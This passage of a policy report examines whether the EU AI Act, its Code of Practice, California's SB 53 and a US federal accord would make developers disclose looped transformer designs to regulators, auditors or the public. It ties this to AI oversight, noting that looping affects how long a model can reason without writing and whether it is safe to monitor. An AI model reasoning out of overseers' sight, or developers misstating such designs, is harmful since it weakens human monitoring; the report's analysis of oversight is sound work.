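The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, already gives regulators, but not the public, access to information about a model's architecture. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Annex XI lists what the documentation covers, including the architecture, number of parameters, design specifications and training process, with the key design choices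 and the reasons for them. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", it adds a description of how the software components fit together, where applicable.

These duties seem broad enough to cover looping, which is a key design choice on any ordinary reading of the term. A provider that omitted it would have trouble claiming that its documentation was complete.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, requires less. Its documentation form has an entry for a general description of the architecture and gives "a transformer architecture" as an example. A looped transformer would also fit that description. A separate entry on design specifications covers the main choices and their rationale, but only in enough detail to give a basic insight. A signatory could probably complete the form without disclosing its model's depth. For models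 with systemic risk, the Code also requires a report to the AI Office that includes a high-level description of the architecture.

If a provider gives a short answer, the AI Office can request further information. If that is not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission may request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The code would show how often each block runs and which stored keys and values each pass reads. No other law discussed here gives outsiders as much power to examine a closed model's architecture.

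| Reader | What the EU rules provide |
|---|---|
| AI Office | Full documentation on request; source code if an evaluation needs it |
| National authorities | Documentation on request, where they need it for their supervisory tasks |
| Companies that build on the model | A shorter document that still covers architecture and number of parameters |
| Public | A summary of the training data, with no description of the architecture |

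Annex XII, in the third row, covers information for companies that build the model into their own products, and it also lists the architecture and number of parameters. The Act lets providers protect their trade secrets here, and the Code's form lets them give these companies a size range, while the authorities get a more exact figure. Such a company might therefore learn that a model is a transformer with more than a trillion parameters, which would not help it judge how long the model can reason without writing.

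The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released Astra a month after enforcement began, so Astra had no grace period in the European market.

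Wan and colleagues list Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer as full signatories of the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that its documentation is adequate. Five of the seven companies that scored zero on both architecture indicators have therefore promised to document their architectures for the regulator. Four of the five that scored on both did not sign, including DeepSeek and Meta. A company can be secretive toward the public while cooperating with the AI Office.

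The public gains little directly from these rules, because the authorities have to protect trade secrets in the documents they receive. If the AI Office asked OpenAI whether Astra loops, outside researchers might never hear the answer. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of their documentation, but it cannot compel them to. Confidential documentation can still discourage false public statements, because a regulator can ask a company why its public statements differ from its documentation.

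### California's law and the federal accord

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires a developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a report listing the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarize their risk assessments for each new model and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send state officials summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally.

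The law does not require any developer to disclose an architecture to the public or the state. It does not require outside evaluation either, though a developer must report any evaluation that took place. A developer may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must describe the nature of the redaction, give a reason and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 could still affect what developers say about their designs. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer could decline to say whether its model uses a loop without breaking the law, but it might break the law if it falsely and publicly denied using one and cited the lack of a loop as proof that the model was safe to monitor.

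The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with the power to act. The list doesn't include private evaluators, so the state's protection would not clearly cover employees who report false depth figures to the evaluator, as Redwood suggests they could. A developer would have to guarantee such a channel by contract.

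The federal government relies on voluntary commitments, set out in September in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. To carry them out, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported on December 3. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply.

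It is unclear from the terms reported so far whether these auditors may see a model's architecture. An audit of internal controls normally checks whether a company follows its own procedures. The auditor could ask who approved a new design, whether anyone assessed its effect on monitoring beforehand, and whether the approval came before or after training. Meeting minutes might be enough to answer these questions, even if the auditor never learned how many layers the model has. To confirm a claim about depth, the auditor would also need the design documents or the code, and someone on the team who could read them.
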